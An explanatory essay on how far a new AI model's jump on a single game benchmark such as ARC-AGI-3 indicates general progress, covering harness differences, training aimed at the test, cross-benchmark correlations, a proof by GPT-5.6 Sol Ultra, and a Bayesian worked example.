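ARC Prize keeps scores from its standard harness separate from scores from the Provider Adapter, which preserves hidden reasoning, because the two "answer different evaluation questions". But OpenAI's launch table listed 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that Astra had used OpenAI's harness and that the changes didn't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Many readers missed the difference. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had compared the two figures without mentioning the different harnesses.

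The comparison is wrong because it changes the model and the harness together. A fair one needs both models on the same harness:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI made the 30% estimate, according to intenex, a forum commenter who quoted it from the launch scorecard. The estimate is plausible because Sol scored 38.3% with these settings on the public games and did worse on the semi-private games in the official test.

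Astra gained 55 points on the standard harness and about 70 on the one that preserves reasoning, but it passes all three working tests only on the standard harness. With reasoning preserved, Sol would already have scored well above 10%, and Astra's score would have been a little over three times Sol's.

Even the 7.8% and 62.7% scores may not be perfectly comparable. Both models had some written memory, because ARC Prize had already told models in its spring prompt that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. But the harness may have handled long games differently in July and September, so a small part of the 55-point difference could come from the software.

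The harness also affects how much reasoning effort matters. ARC Prize found that Astra's standard score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 54.8% at high, 59.3% at the next level and 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, all four scores were between 98.4% and 99.9%. TNW reported that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning was switched off. That is 34 points higher than its best standard score.

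Scores near 100% can't separate the leading models. ARC Prize's results table lists Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 at between 97.5% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, presumably with the Provider Adapter. On the standard harness, their scores were more than 30 points apart. The next successor could still make a jump on the standard harness, but not with the adapter.

To check for a harness effect, a tester should run both models on both harnesses. If four runs are too many, the most useful one to add is the old model on the new harness, which was missing from OpenAI's table.

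### Training aimed at the test

A developer can also train a model on a test's own questions or on very similar ones. This changes the model but may not improve it much beyond the test. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of this overfitting. In task-specific overfitting, the model or its harness has been prepared for particular games. To show how far this can go, ARC Prize released a harness that replays human moves and scores 100% on every public game. In domain-specific overfitting, the model or harness has been prepared for games of the same kind, for example through practice on many invented lookalikes.

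Keeping the test games secret mostly prevents the task-specific kind. The protection is incomplete because ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to developers' servers to test their models. ARC Prize therefore requires developers to agree not to retain the data, and it plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

Keeping the test puzzles secret gives much less protection against training on similar ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the successful reasoning. The developer can repeat this until it has covered millions of puzzles. A hidden puzzle from the same family will then resemble puzzles the model has trained on.

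ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a trace of Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, in which the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers, but ARC Prize's prompt didn't name the test or say which colour each number stood for. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC data in training, but it doesn't show how much that data raised its score.

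The same suspicion arose over Claude Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3. As The Decoder pointed out, Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from this genre of game, but accepted that the Witness results can't establish what data Anthropic used.

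Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. The unusual game could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. The puzzle with common mechanics may not have tested novelty. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 made broader gains on Witness, though they were far smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3.

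The difference in gains is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same improvement can add very different numbers of points on two tests. Opus 4.8 scored near the bottom of the scale on ARC-AGI-3, where squared scoring makes later progress look faster. So a model with no special training could gain much more on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness.

Comparing Opus 5 with Fable 5 partly avoids this problem, because neither scored near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic's Fable-class models scored around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, about 10 points less than Opus 5, but Fable 5 tied with Opus 5 on Witness. That fits Ning's explanation. But 10 points is equivalent to only five or six of the 55 games, so the gap could also be due to luck.

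In February, Chollet predicted that models would reach the top of ARC-AGI-3 in about a year and that scores would "go up fast" if the big developers directly targeted it, according to another commenter in the thread where intenex posted. GPT-6 Astra reached the top about six months after the test came out, at least with the Provider Adapter. Targeted training would explain the speed, but so would faster general progress.

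ARC Prize looks for overfitting by tracking the gap between scores on the public and semi-private games. The gap is hard to interpret because ARC Prize's documents differ on which set is harder. The April paper describes the private games as significantly harder, while the later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's higher score on the public games is consistent with the paper's description. A change in the gap from one model to the next is more informative than its size, but practice on similar games may raise both scores, so even a change in the gap can fail to reveal it.

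A better check is to alter the rules or disguise the pieces after the new model comes out, then run both models on the altered game. The old model needs to be retested because the alteration may make the game harder for any model. When Valmeekam and colleagues disguised Blocksworld, o1-preview's score fell by nearly half and GPT-4o's fell to zero, so most of the gap between them remained. Without GPT-4o's result, the drop in o1-preview's score might have suggested that it had relied on familiar wording.

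## What a jump on one game says about general progress

Suppose a tester has made all these checks and the successor still plays the game much better. People often go on to conclude that AI in general has advanced. That conclusion rests on three claims:

1. The successor really plays the game better.
2. It does so because of a broader ability, such as planning ahead.
3. That ability matters for other work.

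The checks are enough to test the first claim. The other two need separate evidence, because a model could get much better at Connect Four without getting better at anything else.

### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which is the best reason to think the ability is broad. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the models they share. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks on different subjects as between benchmarks on the same subject. This is why Ho and colleagues can fit most scores well with a single latent capability.

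Models that score higher on other benchmarks also tend to score higher on games. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, and this sum captured about half of it. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.27 for BALROG, a set of games. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which probably makes scores on different benchmarks look somewhat more closely related than they are.

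But these correlations include models released years apart, and almost any test would rank GPT-2, from 2019, below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about how two consecutive releases compare. Suppose five successive models score 5, 10, 50, 55 and 95 on one game and 5, 45, 50, 90 and 95 on another. Both games put the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. Yet every release that gained 40 points on one game gained only 5 on the other.

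The correlations also don't explain why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. A jump on a game is good evidence of general progress in the deep world, but in the contingent world it may only show that the developer worked on games or similar tasks.

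Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. After removing the common pattern, it found a weaker one that distinguished Claude models, which were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at images and advanced maths. That fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. But this weaker pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

### Six games and the abilities behind them

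*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested 13 models on six video games to look more closely at what games measure. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one permanently stuck. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together, and in Candy Crush, the player lines up matching sweets. Ace Attorney is a courtroom story in which the player looks for contradictions in testimony. The other two games were Tetris and Super Mario Bros.

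The researchers then compared eight of the models' game results with their scores on 20 established benchmarks. Sokoban results correlated strongly with maths and coding, and Ace Attorney results with language. They also tried to predict how the models ranked on each game from their results in five subjects. In the table, a larger weight means the subject counted for more in the prediction, and the last column shows how closely the predictions matched the real rankings.

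| Game | Language | Physics | Visual | Maths | Coding | Correlation with real ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 0.93 |
| Tetris | 1.76 | 0.00 | 1.36 | 1.98 | 2.22 | 0.83 |
| Candy Crush | 0.68 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 2.46 | 0.86 |
| Ace Attorney | 3.39 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
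| 2048 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

If these weights are right, a jump at Sokoban suggests progress in maths and coding but is little evidence of progress in language. The differences are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. Each prediction fits five weights and a constant to only eight models, so it could match the rankings well by luck.

The simple correlations have the same problem. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual 5% test. The researchers left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much, and compared the remaining games with the benchmarks in 100 pairs. About five of those pairs would pass by chance even if no game were related to any benchmark. Maths also has a positive weight for all six games, as we would expect if they all drew on one general ability.

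A training experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it changed a model's skill at one game and measured what else changed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a simplified version of either Sokoban or Tetris. The table shows some of its scores before and after training.

| Task | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
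| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Blocksworld, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| WebShop (simulated online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Sokoban training also made the model better at Tetris, at one kind of planning puzzle and at shopping. It didn't help with school maths, where the score was already close to 90, and the model got worse at database queries. So the model learned something broader than Sokoban, but much narrower than general intelligence. If a developer had released the trained model as a successor, someone who tested only Sokoban would have found a gain of almost 13 points and could rightly have expected better planning, but would have been wrong to expect better database work too.

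An improvement may not even extend to harder versions of the same game, such as those with larger boards. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave models 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. The rules stayed the same across levels, but GPT-5's solve rate fell from 83.8% on the trivial puzzles to 69.5% and 58.1% on the next two levels, and to 5.7% on the puzzles that people find hard.

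### Releases that jumped on one game

A more direct check is to see how a release that jumped on one game scored on others. *LMGAME-BENCH* includes three pairs of a model and its successor. These are the raw scores with the researchers' harness, and the scales differ between games.

| Game | Random play | GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | o1 to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 2.3 | 2.3 to 8.0 |
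| Tetris | 10.2 | 14.0 to 13.7 | 14.7 to 16.3 | 35 to 42 |
| 2048 | 100.4 | 106.7 to 105.7 | 108.2 to 113.3 | 128.9 to 128.0 |
| Candy Crush | 116.5 | 147 to 182 | 106 to 484 | 159 to 647 |
| Ace Attorney | 0 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 7 | 16 to 16 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 987 | 2,047 to 2,126 | 1,268 to 1,419 | 855 to 3,445 |

From o1 to o3, the scores on Candy Crush and Super Mario Bros. quadrupled and the Sokoban score more than tripled, but the 2048 score stayed the same. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Candy Crush score also more than quadrupled, while the Tetris score barely changed. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because most of the o1 and o3 scores come from a single run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used extended reasoning while 3.5 didn't. Still, anyone who tested only Candy Crush would have badly overestimated the improvement at 2048.

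The two releases that passed all three tests on Waugh's pencil puzzles had mixed results elsewhere. Opus 4.6 gained 31 points over Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-2 but scored only 0.25% on ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly five times as many pencil puzzles as Gemini 3 Pro, but only 12 more of the 360 planning problems that Corrêa and colleagues wrote.

In one famous case, a jump on a puzzle did accompany a general advance. ARC Prize (2025) argues that its benchmark "pinpointed the arrival" of AI reasoning systems in 2024, when o3 made its leap on ARC-AGI-1. Reasoning models also made big gains on Blocksworld, chess and newly invented games, so the ARC result was a sign of broad progress. "Pinpointed" slightly overstates the benchmark's timing, since OpenAI had released o1-preview three months earlier.

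A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require broad ability. ARC Prize reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, a specialised network with 7 million parameters, scored 45%. GPT-3 has about 25,000 times as many parameters. CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters and learns only from the puzzle it is solving, scored 20%. GPT-4o, which can write essays and computer programs, scored 5%. A jump by a general-purpose language model is better evidence of general progress than a high score from a network built for the puzzles, but only if the developer didn't also train the model for them.

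### Failing the same puzzles

If one general ability mattered most, we would expect different models to find the same puzzles hard. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles that hobbyists had set for one another on a website, including riddles, ciphers and logic problems. Many of the puzzles need more outside knowledge than a simple reasoning game. Nine models attempted the same 255 puzzles, and 193 of them ran without technical errors for every model.

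The models tended to fail the same puzzles. Opus 5.5 failed 28% of the 193 puzzles overall, but 73% of the ones that GPT-6.1 Sol failed. By the published counts, it failed only 14% of the ones that GPT-6.1 Sol solved. About a quarter of the puzzles were solved by all nine models, and 17 were solved by none. So the puzzles have a rough order of difficulty that holds across developers, much as we would expect if capability lay on a single scale.

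Riddles made up 75 of the 193 puzzles but only three of the 17 that no model solved. The unsolved puzzles more often hid a message in how they were presented. A model could therefore do very well on riddles and still fail to solve these.

A newer model also fails some puzzles that its predecessor solved. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 131 of the 193 puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 148 but missed 13 of those 131. These misses are mostly noise rather than a loss of ability. When Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 twice on about 210 puzzles with identical prompts, each model failed 9 to 13 puzzles on the second run that it had solved on the first, and solved 9 to 13 that it had failed.

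GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.8% on the full set, up from 60.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models improved much less, from 62.9% for Opus 4.8 to 66.1% for Opus 5.5, a difference within sampling error. Yet Opus 5, released between them, scored 20 times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.8 had no limit on its reasoning and Opus 5.5 ran at medium effort, so the comparison may understate the progress. But if general reasoning had improved as much as the ARC-AGI-3 score, the gain should have been easier to see here. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether their test measures general reasoning or only skill at puzzles.

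### A low score alongside new mathematics

Low game scores can be just as misleading. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge asked how a model that works on open mathematical problems could fail games that most people can work out in minutes.

That same month, a version called GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. The conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines. According to the conjecture, if a network can't be split in two by removing a single line, it has a list of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces form such a list, because every edge borders two faces.

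The proof turns the search for the loops into a set of equations, using arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If the equations had no solution, some of them would add up to 0 = 1, which the proof shows is impossible. *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (2026) goes through this argument, and *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026) gives a second account, with small changes to make it easier to follow. Both treat the theorem as proved, and the second credits the proof to GPT-5.6.

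GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra took just under an hour to produce the proof, with 64 copies working in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called the proof "short, elementary" and thought people could have found it in the 1980s. Bloom thinks the model succeeded partly because it kept trying small variations after the obvious approach failed, but expects this to work on only a small share of open problems.

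A single proof is also a selected result. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI timed the announcement to the model's public release. But the proof wasn't a fluke, since OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten more results on long-standing problems on August 1. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, while the best released models were scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

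Part of the contrast comes from the set-up, since the ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted Sol's reasoning after every move and the proof came from many copies working together. A statistics problem allows a closer comparison between Sol and its predecessor. Edgar Dobriban, a statistician, used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to disprove a 30-year-old conjecture about a common method for limiting false positives. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* reports that several GPT-5.5 agents had failed to solve it in roughly 20 hours. One problem is no better a sample than one game, but both results show a large improvement over GPT-5.5, even though Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score was a poor 7.8%, 18 times GPT-5.5's.

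### Whether the ability matters for other work

Even a broad ability may not be useful for a particular job. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out a gap between a score and the ability it measures, and another between that ability and what people care about. In Lewis's football example, faster runners tend to be better players, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. Similarly, a higher game score is some evidence that a model is better at other work, but we can't infer how much better from the size of the jump.

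Lewis also notes that different jobs require different success rates. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs is valuable even if it usually fails, but an autopilot that is right 97% of the time is useless. Mathematics is like the first case, because one correct proof is enough and people can check it, while much ordinary work is closer to the second.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those with no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they solved at least one question in every group. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging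 from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The test probably makes models look less reliable than they are on typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once. But the same gap could easily go unnoticed when a model jumps ahead on a game. A successor that scores 40% where its predecessor scored 4% has made a qualitative jump but still fails most of the time.

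Images were the main weakness in Humanity's First Exam. They accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped far less with them than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 questions that require careful looking, such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5 did best and solved nine, while Claude Fable 5 solved three. Three people averaged 96.1%. Most simple reasoning games are given to the model as text, so a jump on one of them is very weak evidence of progress on work that depends on seeing.

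### How far one jump should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine all this. Let G mean that the successor is a general advance, clearly better than its predecessor at most kinds of reasoning work. The odds of G after a jump are:

odds after = odds before × P(jump if G) / P(jump if not G)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often a jump happens when the model is a general advance than when it isn't.

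Suppose the tester starts with a 30% belief in G. If G is true, the chance of a jump on any one game is 40%. If G is false, the chance is still 10%, because the developer may have improved something narrow or trained on similar games. These numbers are illustrative, but they imply that 19% of releases jump (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1), which matches the 5 in 27 from the pencil puzzles and ARC-AGI-3.

The odds before the test are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.10, or 4. A jump therefore raises the odds to 1.71, a probability of 63%. The table continues the example.

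| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a general advance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 30% |
| Jump on one game | 4 | 63% |
| No jump on that game | 0.67 | 22% |
| Jumps on two independent games | 16 | 87% |
| Jump on one, no jump on an independent second | 2.7 | 53% |
| Jumps on two very similar games | 5.3 | 70% |
| At least one jump in ten games, with only the jump reported | 1.5 | 40% |

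A jump on one game roughly doubles the tester's estimate of the probability that the successor is a general advance, but still leaves more than a one-in-three chance that it isn't. The lack of a jump changes the estimate much less, since most general advances wouldn't produce a jump on a given game.

A second game adds a lot of evidence only if it is independent, meaning that the two games don't share a narrow reason for a jump. A model that has trained on Sokoban, for example, will probably improve at other box-pushing puzzles too. In the row for similar games, a model that has jumped on the first game also jumps on the second 80% of the time if G is true and 60% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of the second jump is therefore only 1.33, which raises the probability of G from 63% to 70%, compared with 87% for independent games.

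A post on release day is weak evidence for G if the person tried ten games and mentioned only a success. As the last row shows, at least one jump in ten independent games is almost certain if G is true, but it also happens 65% of the time if G is false.

The result depends most on how often jumps happen without a general advance, which nobody has measured. If that rate is 5% instead of 10%, one jump raises the probability of a general advance to 77%. If it is 25%, perhaps because developers often train on popular games, the probability rises only to 41%. The result also depends on the starting probability, so a tester who gave a minor point release a 10% chance of being a general advance would reach 31% after one jump.

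After a new model jumps ahead at Sokoban, a tester will therefore learn more by trying it on Ace Attorney or an ordinary office task than on another grid puzzle.
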